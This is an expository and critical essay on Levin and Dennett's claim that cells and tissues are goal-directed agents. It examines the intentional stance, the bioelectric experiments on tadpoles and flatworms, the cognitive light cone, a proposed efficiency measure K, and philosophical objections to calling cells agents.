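# "Cognition All the Way Down": Levin and Dennett on Goals and Agency from Cells to Organisms

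## The essay and the intentional stance

In October 2020 the online magazine Aeon published *Cognition all the way down*, an essay by the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Levin and Dennett (2020) argue that the parts of a living body have goals. In their view, cells, tissues and organs are agents, in the sense that they use information to pursue goals, and they differ from animals and people in degree. A cell does not know that it has a goal, and Levin and Dennett do not think it needs to.

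Levin and Dennett both worked at Tufts University in Massachusetts. Levin directs the Allen Discovery Center there and studies how embryos and regenerating animals build their bodies. Scientific American places him at the forefront of basal cognition, a young field whose researchers look for learning, memory and problem-solving in cells and in organisms without brains. Dennett, who died in 2024, co-directed the university's Center for Cognitive Studies. His best-known idea, the intentional stance, is a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. The essay applies this method to the parts of the body.

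### What caution costs biologists

Biologists routinely write that antibodies seek their targets or that a cell figures out where it is. When pressed, most say they mean this figuratively, to help students and lay readers. Levin and Dennett call this caution commendable but say it has become a straitjacket that keeps biologists away from their most promising hypotheses.

Levin and Dennett's precedent is behaviourism, the school of psychology that admitted only measurable behaviour and its causes. While it was dominant, psychologists could not explain people's actions by their hopes, plans or fears. Cognitive scientists dropped this ban more than fifty years ago and began to talk of goals, expectations and internal maps, but biologists accepted such talk only for creatures with brains. Levin and Dennett retell a question that the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser put to B. F. Skinner, the most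 famous behaviourist: "You think we shouldn't anthropomorphise people?" They want biologists to take the joke as applying to them too. They add that talk of purpose need not be mystical, because engineers have had a sober science of purposeful mechanisms since the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s.

In *Cognition all the way down*, a podcast episode that shares the essay's name, the writer Melanie Challenger (2023) asked Levin and Dennett why people resist the idea. Levin replied that biology had its great successes by turning from naive anthropomorphism to mechanism, and that biologists fear sliding back. But he said nobody takes reduction all the way down. Biologists who ask for a reductionist explanation want biochemistry, not quantum foam, and they choose to stop at molecules without any science requiring it. Physicists also worked at a higher level when they found the gas laws by giving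 up on tracking each particle.

*The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post from the month of the essay's publication, is broadly sympathetic, but the blogger suggests in the comments that biologists lose nothing by putting "want" in quotation marks. Levin and Dennett would have to answer that this disclaimer changes which experiments people think of trying, for example in bioengineering. According to *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a short digest of the essay, they warn that engineers who treat cells as "dumb bricks" will try to micromanage them into working organs and fail, and will not know which genes to edit when they want an organ for transplant.

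### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, first set out his three stances with a chess computer. A thermostat, which he used later, is simpler.

From the physical stance, one predicts the thermostat's behavior from its materials and the laws of physics. A metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit, which starts the boiler. This stance should always work in principle, and it is the only one that predicts a breakdown, for instance after a flood has soaked the wiring. From the design stance, one assumes the device does what its makers built it to do. If the dial is set to 20 degrees, the boiler will run whenever the room is colder, whether there is a metal strip or a silicon chip behind the dial. From the intentional stance, one asks what the thermostat ought to believe, given where it is, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. It believes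 the room is too cold and wants it warmer, so it will switch on the boiler.

A thermostat doesn't need the last description, because the design stance already predicts what it will do. But by 1971, Dennett wrote, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, and an opponent's best hope was to ask which move would be most rational. He expected this method to work wherever there is reason to think a system is well designed for its ends. Natural selection supplies such a reason for living things, so his argument already extended to biology half a century before the essay.

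In 1971, Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself, and made clear that he was not claiming that chess computers really have beliefs. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) goes further. It holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way.

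Dennett avoids treating everything as an agent by excluding cases where the intentional stance yields no new predictions. He admits that a lectern behaves exactly like an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He rules it out because we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit.

The opposite worry is that nothing counts as a believer, or at least that believing depends on who is watching. Dennett considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of Martians so good at physics that they can predict Wall Street particle by particle, without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. We might be mere thermostats to them, but Dennett says they would miss something real. They could predict every movement of a broker's finger as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, and not see that countless other movements, by other people,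 would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anybody looks for it, but it can be described only in terms of beliefs and desires. So for Dennett, we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

Dennett also imagines adding abilities to the thermostat. The original device's "beliefs" are barely about heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. He then gives it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. It can also choose the boiler fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job, and makes it more natural to say that its states are about this room and this boiler. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins. But he warns that the differences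 of degree are so great that understanding a simple system tells you very little about the inner workings of a complex one such as a person, which enthusiasts for thinking cells might keep in mind.

Not everyone on Dennett's side agrees that a thermostat wants anything. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition that an animal looking for food meets and a thermostat does not. The animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore groups cases that the chemistry does not. A thermostat's behavior has one mechanism in every case, so saying that it wants something groups nothing new. Levin's own test for intelligence is similar. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) adopt William James's idea that intelligence is the capacity to reach a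 goal by different means.

### The argument in steps

With the stance in hand, the essay's case runs roughly as follows.

1. Evolution builds competence without comprehension. Dennett's phrase means doing a task well without understanding it or the reasons for it. Dennett, in *‘A Perfect and Beautiful Machine’*, a 2012 article for The Atlantic, credited the idea to both Darwin and Alan Turing. People tend to assume that skill flows from understanding, which is why we send children to school, and competence without comprehension turns that round. Natural selection understands nothing and produces eyes. Turing's machine need only tell a one from a zero and act on the difference, and an engineer can build very complicated abilities out of such steps.

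2. An agent in this sense need not be conscious. A long passage of the essay, which the hostile blog post *Why Imagining "Cognition All the Way Down" Does Nothing to Explain Morphogenesis* (2022) reproduces, sets the terms. Agents need no consciousness, no understanding and no mind. They do need a structure that lets them use information to perform tasks, starting with keeping themselves going and adjusting to their surroundings. An organ or a single cell can meet that description as well as a whole animal can. Other scientists ask for more: the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own.

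3. Human goals are not the only real ones. Levin and Dennett reject the picture on which people have "real" goals and everything else has "as if" goals. They call it a simplistic essentialism, in a passage that appears in Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020), a critical article that quotes the essay at length.

4. Agency is therefore a continuum, and the useful question about any system is how much of it the system has. The essay's yardstick is the size of the goals. A single cell keeps its own chemistry steady, while tissues, brains and ant colonies can reach for larger things. Levin later proposed a practical test as well, in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022): what does it take to change the system's behaviour? A clock needs rewiring and a thermostat a new setting. Animals respond to training, and a human being may respond to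 a good argument.

Most biologists could easily accept the first two steps. The third is harder to accept and relies heavily on the view Dennett had reached by 1981, that successful prediction is all there is to having a belief or a goal. If that is right, no further fact could make a person's goals real and a cell's merely metaphorical. Without that premise, the continuum could equally be one of more and less apt metaphors.

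### The model car

Levin and Dennett illustrate the difference between evolved and manufactured mechanisms with a story, which Mind Matters reprints. You order a remote-controlled model car and receive a box with hundreds of unlabelled parts and no instructions. You have the dexterity to assemble the car, but you don't know where the parts go. A manual in Russian would be nearly useless if you couldn't read Russian. Then you find a slip of paper with directions to put the parts in a large kettle of water, bring it to a low boil and stir. As the parts tumble about, tabs slide into slots and nuts screw onto bolts. A few hours later, you dry off a fully assembled, working car.

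An ordinary kit relies on the know-how of the person who reads the manual. A developing embryo has DNA, which Levin and Dennett describe as a parts list and instruction book, but no intelligent assembler to follow it. They argue that the parts can assemble themselves because cells have their own competence and "decide" where to go, which signals to release and which neighbours to stick to.

Mind Matters, whose publisher champions human exceptionalism, objects that a great many people must have worked to make a self-assembling toy car possible. This is true of the toy, because parts that assemble themselves in hot water would be much harder to design than ordinary ones. But Levin and Dennett say that natural selection did the designing in the biological case, so the objection is persuasive only to someone who already doubts that natural selection could do it.

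The fantasy has a different weakness. It shows that assembly can happen without an assembler, but not that the parts are trying to do anything. A bolt in the kettle needs only the right shape for random motion to bring it into place, much as happens when a crystal grows, and nobody calls a crystal an agent. Levin's laboratory has seen cells do more than this (tadpoles with scrambled faces still turn into largely normal frogs), and the claim about goals has to rest on findings of that sort.

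### How far down

Levin and Dennett's agents need not experience anything, so the essay offers no theory of where experience is found. Its title could suggest panpsychism, the view that mind or experience belongs in some measure to all matter, but Levin and Dennett do set a lower limit on cognition. That limit is well below the cell, since they call even ribosomes and proofreading enzymes smart. The test Dennett gave Challenger is whether a thing can make mistakes. A stone rolling down a hill can't go the wrong way, because making a mistake requires using information.

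Physicists sometimes say that an electron "wants" to be somewhere, and *The beginnings of purpose* imagines a panpsychist asking why the essay should stop at biology. The blogger answers, following the essay, that we can already predict what an electron will do from the laws of physics, so treating it as an agent adds no predictive power, just as with the lectern. Those laws are little practical help in predicting what a mouse will do.

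Some nonliving things also meet this minimum, however. Dennett told Challenger that every living thing is a "cognizer", even athlete's foot, but also that many very simple mechanisms can make mistakes. A thermostat with a match held under it, for example, will let the room go cold. Levin and Resnik accept this and allow that viruses, corporations and robots can be agents. Dennett did not think any of this conferred moral standing. He joked that we would all have to commit suicide if it were wrong to harm any cognizer.

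### A method and a claim about what exists

The essay combines two proposals, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is practical. It says that biologists should treat cells as agents because this will help them design better experiments. Dennett told Challenger that researchers learn about a system by getting it to go wrong. They ask what it can tell apart and what it "knows", then try to give it a false belief and see whether it acts on it. He called this "behaviourism on steroids", since the evidence is still behaviour, and he was clear that the aim is still to find the mechanism. The main example is Levin's work on flatworms. His team altered a pattern of voltages across the worms' tissue and then cut the worms. The middle pieces grew two heads, with no change to the genome.

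Put this way, the proposal should be judged by its results. Levin and Dennett call it "risky, but the payoff in insight can be large." Bourrat and Barron (2026) are more guarded in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, but they agree that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than mechanistic ones and can suggest hypotheses. Levin has since sounded less worried about the risk. In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, he and the roboticist Josh Bongard claim that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it. That seems too general, because which error is worse depends on the case. Overestimating agency could, for example, lead a laboratory to spend years looking for a memory that doesn't exist.

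The second proposal is that the goals are literally there. Levin's wording on this has varied. In *Modular cognition*, a 2022 essay with the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, he urged biologists to "embrace the intentional stance" as "no longer a metaphor, but a serious hypothesis". (Some blogs discuss that line alongside the 2020 essay, but it does not appear there.) A year later he told Challenger that talk of what cells know is "an entirely proper use of a metaphor", one that makes testable predictions. In 2026 Levin and Resnik wrote of "mentalistic metaphors", called their claim pragmatist, and said that experiments must justify such terms case by case.

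They also say that a system has a goal whenever goal-based tools, such as those of control theory or behavioural science, work well for predicting and controlling it. This definition nearly closes the gap between the two proposals. Dennett treated beliefs the same way in 1981, but he insisted that the success of the stance is an objective fact, whereas Levin and Resnik call the detection of agency observer-dependent and "not objective". For anyone who accepts the definition, each successful experiment is direct evidence of a real goal. Someone who thinks a goal must be more than that can accept all of Levin's results and use the method in the laboratory without taking "wants" literally.

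## How small goals are said to combine into large ones

Levin and Dennett propose that cells can share information so thoroughly that the group pursues a goal none of its members could pursue alone. This is how they connect the goals they attribute to cells with the goals of the person those cells make up. Most of the evidence comes from Levin's laboratory, and it concerns how bodies take shape more than how animals behave.

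### From a cell to a limb

A single cell keeps its acidity, salts and energy supply within narrow limits. When one of these drifts, the cell's machinery corrects the difference, much as a thermostat does with temperature. Engineers call the value such a system maintains its "set point", which is the simplest kind of goal in the essay's sense. A lone cell's goals are small because they concern conditions in and around one cell over a short time.

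Many animal cells also connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, protein channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. Levin emphasizes how this differs from ordinary chemical signalling. A hormone docks on the outside of a cell, so it plainly comes from elsewhere. But if an injury raises the calcium level in one cell, some of the calcium can leak through a gap junction into its neighbour. The neighbour is then in much the same state as if it had been injured itself, and nothing about the calcium marks where it came from. Levin infers that the two cells in effect share a memory, which makes it hard for either to act against the other.

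A connected network can also hold a set point of its own. Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, because pumps and channels keep more of some ions on one side than on the other. Some of the channels that set this voltage also respond to it, and each cell's voltage affects its neighbours' through the gap junctions. A circuit with this kind of feedback can have several stable states and will stay in one until something pushes it hard enough, like a light switch. So a tissue can hold a bioelectric pattern of higher and lower voltages that no single cell contains. Levin claims that some of these patterns are set points for anatomy. When a salamander loses a leg it grows another, and growth stops once the leg has the right size and shape. On Levin's account, the network can register that the leg is finished, which no single cell in the stump could do.

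The cells keep their own small goals throughout, and they don't have to agree. Levin told Challenger that the organs of an embryo compete for both nutrients and information. Dennett added that living systems very often control themselves through a tug of war between opposed processes, because the outcome is usually right.

On this picture, a cell that closes its gap junctions loses access to the shared pattern and has only its original set points left. It feeds, divides and moves to wherever conditions suit it, and the rest of the body is only its environment. Levin explains cancer as a shrinking of the cell's self, rather than an increase in its selfishness. Levin and Dennett write that blocking communication between cells can start a cancer, and that reconnecting cancer cells electrically can return them to the normal upkeep of the tissue.

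The usual explanation of cancer, that mutations damage the genes that control growth, is compatible with the paper's account. But a mutated cell might close its gap junctions as one effect among many, and the lost connection would then be a symptom rather than the cause. Levin's flatworm experiments also complicate the paper's account. His team blocked gap junctions in pieces of worm for about three days, and nearly all the pieces grew into well-formed worms, a quarter of them with an extra head. The block was partial and brief, so this result doesn't refute the account of cancer, but it does suggest that weakening the connections between cells can change a large goal without shrinking it to the size of a cell.

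### Scrambled faces

A tadpole's eyes, nostrils and jaws have to move to form a frog's face. According to Levin, biologists used to think that genes specify a fixed set of movements. If so, a tadpole with misplaced organs should become a frog with misplaced organs.

Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin tested this in 2012 by disabling a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes in frog embryos. This changed the cells' voltage, acidity and gene activity and led to a wide range of facial defects. When they measured the shape of the tadpoles' faces over time, they found that some of the defects disappeared. Levin calls the animals "Picasso tadpoles" and told Challenger that they still became largely normal frogs. The organs moved into place along unusual paths and, according to Levin's 2023 review *Bioelectric networks*, over different distances as needed.

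The tadpoles pass the test that Levin takes from William James, because they reach the same end by a new route. *Bioelectric networks* gives a clearer example from the kidney tubules of newts. Normally, several cells form the wall of the tube. If a newt's cells are abnormally large, fewer of them make a tube of the same size. When the cells are extremely large, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube, which requires a different molecular mechanism.

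The tadpole result has partly held up. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues deformed tadpoles' faces in four other ways, three using drugs or alcohol and one using an injected molecule that hinders cartilage formation. They work at the centre Levin directs, so this is not a fully independent check.

- Thioridazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, gave the clearest recovery. More than 60% of the tadpoles had severely malformed cartilage at the first check and 13% at a later one. Their nostrils were on average more than 10 degrees out of line at first and less than 3 degrees by the end.
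- After the injection, the share with malformed cartilage fell from about 80% to 43%.
- Alcohol did the least damage to cartilage, and severe cases fell from 24% to 12%.
- With ICI 118,551, a drug that acts on adrenaline receptors, 90% or more had severe defects at every stage.

The measurements of eyes, nostrils and mouths covered 120 untreated tadpoles and between 60 and 76 from each of the three groups that improved. Pinet and colleagues conclude that tadpoles can correct "some, but not all" malformations. The animals that failed to recover were often missing pieces of cartilage, which they never grew. Tadpoles at this age can therefore reshape existing parts but not replace missing ones. The reshaping is also uneven, and one tadpole with two misshapen eyes largely corrected only one of them.

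The repairs in both studies took place before metamorphosis, so much of the correction happens while the animal is still building a tadpole's face. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025) reports that it was still unclear after this work how a tadpole detects that its face is wrong. That leaves open Levin's claim, made to Challenger, that the cells "internally represent the final anatomical outcome". A normal face would also result, by new routes where necessary, if each organ moved until it was the right distance from its neighbours, and this would not require the animal to contain any representation of the whole face.

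### Worms with two heads

Levin's group could look for the stored pattern and try to change it in planarians, flatworms that regrow whatever they lose. A middle piece cut from a normal worm grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. In 2010 the group reported that briefly blocking gap junctions could make pieces grow a head at each end, and that these worms kept producing two heads whenever they were cut again.

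The treatment did not work on every worm. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues tested the natural assumption that the remaining worms had been unaffected. They cut the heads and tails off worms from a single clone and put the middle pieces in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, for about three days. The pieces then grew in plain spring water until day 21. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day, so it cannot have directly affected regrowth after later cuts.

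| Worms cut | Treatment after the cut | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal worms | Octanol | Almost 600 | 25% grew two heads, 72% looked normal |
| Two-headed worms | Water | 100 | All grew two heads again |
| Treated worms that looked normal | Water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Treated worms that looked normal | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Two-headed worms | A drug that makes the voltage inside cells more negative | 102 | 34% returned to one head |

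About 3% of the pieces in the first round became shapeless and eyeless. The third row shows the most surprising result. Untreated worms of this kind never grow two heads from pieces of ordinary size, so the treatment had also affected the worms that looked normal.

Durant and colleagues found that these worms had normal tissues and stem cells, as well as normal activity in the head and tail genes they checked, but a voltage-sensitive dye showed a difference. In a normal worm, the cells near the head are less negative inside than those near the tail. The worms that would later grow two heads had a second region with head-like voltage at the tail end. The team used the drug in the last row of the table to test whether this voltage pattern contributes to the change or merely accompanies it. After treatment, a third of the two-headed worms went back to one head and stayed that way through at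 least four more rounds of cutting, while every two-headed worm in the control group stayed two-headed. The drug also cut the rate of two heads among the normal-looking worms to 1%.

This is good evidence that voltage helps determine how many heads a piece will grow, and that the worm's body can retain the effect for weeks without showing it. It is weaker evidence for Levin's account. He told Challenger that his team rewrote the worm's memory of what a correct flatworm looks like, and that the piece then consults this memory and finds that it should make two heads. But a treated worm that looks normal will grow two heads only about one time in four, and neighbouring pieces from one animal can turn out differently. The treatment seems to have changed the odds of growing two heads rather than stored an instruction to do so. In Durant and colleagues' own model, a signal running from head to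 tail normally keeps the one-headed outcome dominant, and octanol breaks this memory down. On that model, the treatment damages an old memory and need not write a new one. The dye also reaches only the outermost layers of cells, so it could not show the voltages deeper in the worm.

The worms pass Dennett's test, which is whether someone can trick the system into a mistake. The cells of a two-headed worm competently build what the pattern in their tissue specifies, but the pattern is wrong. In Dennett's terms, the cells are acting on a false belief. Biologists can trick the cells this way, and according to Levin, a bacterium that lives on planarians can also interfere with the same system, so that worms carrying too many of these bacteria end up with extra heads.

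Since a thermostat passes this test too, being able to reach the goal by a new route is the more demanding requirement.

### The cognitive light cone

Levin uses the cognitive light cone to compare the sizes of goals, which can grow and shrink. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect the event or be affected by it, given that nothing travels faster than light. Levin draws a similar figure for an agent, with space along one axis and time along the other, and marks how far the agent's largest goal extends in each.

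A bacterium's cone is tiny because it seeks a better concentration of sugar only within a few body lengths and remembers only the last few moments. A dog can care about a whole territory and about events from a good while ago, but Levin doubts that it can care what will happen in the next town in a month. A human can work for people on the other side of the world, or for a result that will come only after their death. The cone measures how far an agent's goals reach, not how far it can sense, so looking at a distant star does not enlarge it. In these terms, gap junctions give a group of cells a larger cone than any of its members has, and the cone collapses in cancer.

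The definition of the cone is somewhat ambiguous. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), define it by the scale of the goal that a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles. By that standard, someone who campaigns for world peace has a much smaller cone than their ambitions suggest, because nobody can reliably achieve that goal. If the cone is instead defined by the largest goal an agent can try for, the human cone is enormous, but someone has to establish what the agent is trying for. People can say what they want, but the size of a dog's cone, and even more so a flatworm's, depends on how an observer interprets the animal's behaviour.

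### Putting a number on it

Robert Chis-Ciure, a researcher at the University of Sussex, and Levin also propose a measure of how well a system pursues its goal. Their starting point is the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, who described problem-solving as a search through possible states. To set up a problem, Chis-Ciure and Levin list the states a system can be in, the moves between them, the moves that physics rules out, a score for how good each state is, and a horizon, meaning how many steps ahead the system can look. Intelligence is then the efficiency of the search:

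K = log₁₀ (cost of a blind search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

The blind search makes random moves through the same states under the same restrictions. A K of 0 means that the system does no better than chance. A K of 1 means that its search takes a tenth of the energy or time that the blind search does, and each further point means another tenfold reduction. In principle K compares energy, but both worked cases compare time.

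The simpler case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. It has to travel about ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres. To estimate how long this would take by wandering at random, Chis-Ciure and Levin square the distance and divide by the rate at which these amoebas spread out when there is no signal, 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. This gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that an amoeba following the signal takes about 100 seconds. Wandering at random therefore takes 150 to 200 times as long, so K is about 2.2 or 2.3.

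The amoeba still clearly beats chance under less favourable assumptions. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another standard formula for random wandering would halve the blind time and lower K to about 1.9 or 2. The 100 seconds also look optimistic, since they say elsewhere that the amoeba puts out a 3-micrometre extension about every 15 seconds. If each extension moved the cell forward by its own length, the trip would take 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5.

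Emmons-Bell and colleagues published an experiment in 2019 in which they kept flatworms in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks certain ion channels. Most of the worms lost their heads within three days, but by day 37 they had grown new heads that could tolerate barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differed in activity between the new heads and ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance needs a coordinated change in just ten of these genes, and there are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to pick ten from 2,700. A worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells. If each tried one new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds. K is therefore about 21, which means the worm is about 10²¹ times as efficient as blind search.

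Chis-Ciure and Levin call this figure conservative. But nobody has shown that the number of genes is ten, and K depends on it almost entirely. Keeping all their other figures the same gives the following:

| Genes that must change together | Time for a blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 110 years | 3 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 9 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 20 | 5.6 × 10⁴² years | 44 |

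If two genes are enough, the worm does barely better than chance, and if one is enough it does worse. The calculation also assumes that the blind search goes through every combination, as though only one would work. If a million different combinations gave tolerance, K would fall by about six. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search chosen for comparison, and they count it as a strength that researchers must state their assumptions to use the measure. That is fair, but the figure of 21 still rests mostly on an assumption about genetics that nobody has yet tested.

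We can't use K to rank the worm (21) against the amoeba (2), though Chis-Ciure and Levin want to place amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on one axis. A high K can come from a clever searcher or from a problem that someone has described as having a vast number of wrong answers. K is more useful when the problem stays fixed, as when comparing normal amoebas with mutants on the same course.

K also cannot establish that a system has a goal, because the goal must be specified before K can be calculated. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley gets there much faster than one that moves at random, so its K would be well above zero if the bottom were treated as its goal.

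## Whether calling a cell an agent explains anything

Levin told Challenger that a tadpole's final face is a goal, rather than something that merely emerges over time, because the tissue reaches it despite deformations and other problems. Critics accept the experiments but not this inference, because many things return to the same state after a disturbance without having a goal.

### Goals and stable states

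The most detailed criticism is James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne's *Biological agency* (Journal of Evolutionary Biology, 2025), which calls agency "a concept without a research program". They mainly criticize the biologist Sonia Sultan and her colleagues, who treat whole organisms as agents. But they also name Levin and Dennett among those who encourage a parallel between biological and mental goals, and their arguments apply to tissues at least as much as to organisms.

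DiFrisco and Gawne recognise two kinds of goal. A bacterium's "goals" are outcomes that helped its ancestors reproduce, so natural selection explains why it pursues them and feedback mechanisms explain how. A person can also form a mental picture of an arbitrary goal, such as winning a game, but this takes a complex nervous system. They see no third kind, common to yeast, ferns and mammals, that the word "agency" could refer to.

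DiFrisco and Gawne argue that attributing a goal outside these two cases is guesswork. If a stem cell develops into a more specialised cell, we can say that this was its goal, but if it dies instead, we could just as well say that it was trying to die. Reaching the same end from many starting points doesn't show that the end is a goal, because animals also tend towards death from every starting point and despite most disturbances. DiFrisco and Gawne want a goal to be identifiable from some feature of the system other than what it ends up doing.

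Their alternative is multistability, in which a system can settle into any of several states, depending on its surroundings, its internal condition and chance. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, has a cluster of genes for digesting lactose. Two regulators, one sensitive to lactose and the other to glucose, switch these genes on when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. A model of the regulators already predicts when this will happen, whether or not a biologist calls it a decision. Some chemical mixtures and heated fluids also switch between stable patterns, and if switching makes the bacterium an agent, it is hard to see why these mixtures and fluids are not agents too.

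Levin's worms fit this description well. The treated worms sometimes grew one head and sometimes two, as they would if the treatment had left them between a one-headed and a two-headed state.

Levin has a better answer to the charge of guesswork. His team used a dye to see the altered voltage pattern before anyone cut the worms again, so they did not have to infer the "goal" from the number of heads that grew. This is the kind of independent evidence DiFrisco and Gawne ask for, but it is only evidence that the worms have a set point, as a thermostat does.

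DiFrisco and Gawne also say that the concept of agency would have to predict goals other than those natural selection supplies. Levin thinks his laboratory's small living constructs, built from frog skin, meet this test. They have their own distinctive behaviour, regenerate and act in groups, and he pointed out to Challenger that evolution never selected for this behaviour. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply by citing the insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Past selection explains that behaviour even though it is now harmful, and a two-headed worm could be a similar misfire. The frog-skin constructs are harder to dismiss, because their behaviour is new rather than an evolved behaviour in the wrong setting. But a new arrangement of cells will have new stable states, so novelty alone doesn't prove that there is a goal.

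Watson (2023) suggests that a system with a goal, unlike one that is merely settling, can accept a worse state for a while to reach a better one later. A settling system takes whatever step improves its state now, as water runs downhill. Watson adds that the ability to accept a worse state can belong to the system itself, rather than to its design, if experience has changed how its parts relate to one another. The worms arguably meet this condition, because one treatment altered how they regrew weeks later. But the experiments don't show them passing through a worse state to reach a better one.

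### A name for something real

In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He says that agency is a phenomenon in need of explanation and was never meant as an alternative to mechanism or natural selection. People likewise accept the word "melting" even though heat and hydrogen bonds explain the process. We can infer from natural selection that hares run from foxes, but not which way a hare will turn, or how it weighs its tiredness against the fox's distance. Ball thinks a theory of agency could explain how living things combine such considerations.

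Ball's account justifies using the word "agent", but it concedes a lot, because it implies that calling a tissue an agent no more explains why it heals than the word "melting" explains why ice turns to water. "Melting" is also a useful category because physicists have a theory that covers ice, iron and wax, and nobody yet has a comparable theory of agency that covers both hares and cells.

One of Ball's examples shows the risk. He compares a fox hunting a hare with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursuing a bacterium. But phages can't swim and only drift until they bump into a bacterium, so there is no pursuit to explain. A white blood cell would have been a better example, because it does crawl after bacteria.

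DiFrisco and Gawne warn about this tendency to see purpose. They cite a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which most viewers see two moving triangles and a circle as bullying or helping one another. Ball answers that the viewers correctly detect agency but attribute it to the shapes instead of to Heider and Simmel, who designed the movements to suggest a story. This is a fair point about the film but helps less with cells, because DiFrisco and Gawne can reply that natural selection shaped the cells' behaviour as the film-makers shaped the movements.

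### Whether the experiments needed it

Levin and Dennett could stop claiming that the intentional stance explains anything and still defend it as a source of ideas for experiments. They note at the start of their essay that even biologists who reject talk of agency have often gained insights by thinking of mechanisms as if they were agents.

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets a stricter standard. An account of agency should show that agency is among the causes of what an organism does, and that the explanation can't do without it. The worm experiments probably don't meet the second condition, because a researcher who thought of the tissue only as a circuit with two stable states would also want to push it from one state to the other, check whether it stayed there, and try to push it back.

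Levin's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes a related objection about whether his methods, which act on ion channels, are "still bottom-up control". He told Challenger that his team tricks the system by manipulating the information it has. He said the researchers don't know how to make a two-headed worm, but the cells do, so the team only has to "convince" them. This is a real advantage for anyone who hopes to regrow a human arm, but it doesn't by itself show that cells are agents, since a person can also use a light switch without knowing the wiring.

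DiFrisco and Gawne accept that a property of the whole can control the parts. Their example is the voltage of a nerve cell, which controls the ion channels that set it. They call this a complex mechanism and see nothing to gain from saying that the voltage has agency.

Biologists might not have thought of these experiments by another route, even if they could have. DiFrisco and Gawne allow that talk of agency is useful where nobody knows how a system works. They mean this as a dismissal, because they think biology has long known enough to do without it. Yet they also say that biologists are far from fully understanding how wounds heal and bodies take shape, and those are the processes Levin uses talk of agency to study.

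### Agents with and without minds

DiFrisco complains in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that much work on agency plays on the ambiguity of the word. Levin and Dennett's essay lends his complaint some support. In a passage that Ball quotes, they write that agents "need not have minds", but in another, which Mind Matters reprints, they write that tissues, organs and swarms "form various kinds of minds" that can remember things and reach for bigger goals.

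The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because agents need not have minds but some may. On this reading, a lone cell is a mindless agent (Levin and Dennett compare cells to "idiot savants") and a mind appears when enough cells combine. But in the second passage, single cells also have some memory and anticipation, though less than combined cells do. So either a cell has a small mind, or a mind requires more than memory and anticipation and Levin and Dennett haven't shown that a tissue has one. The most charitable reading is that "mind" has its ordinary meaning in the first passage and a much less demanding one in the second.

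Levin and Dennett also waver over anthropomorphism. They begin by urging biologists to see its "virtues", but later write that the point is to "naturalise cognition", not to anthropomorphise the growth of bodies.

Using a word in two senses is harmless as long as everyone remembers which sense is meant. *Do bacteria think?*, a 2007 post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, gives the example of someone who notices that the ants in a certain nest do something formally similar to baseball and calls it "ant baseball". The name does no harm until someone else uses the official rules of baseball to predict what the ants will do.

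Levin mostly avoids this mistake. When he calls the worm's voltage pattern a memory, he can point to a test, since the change outlasts the drug. But he also told Challenger that a one-headed worm with a two-headed pattern is representing something that isn't true yet. He described this as a building block of advanced cognition, the ability "to conceive of a state of affairs" that isn't actual. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold room also holds a value that isn't true yet, and nobody would say it conceives of a warm room.

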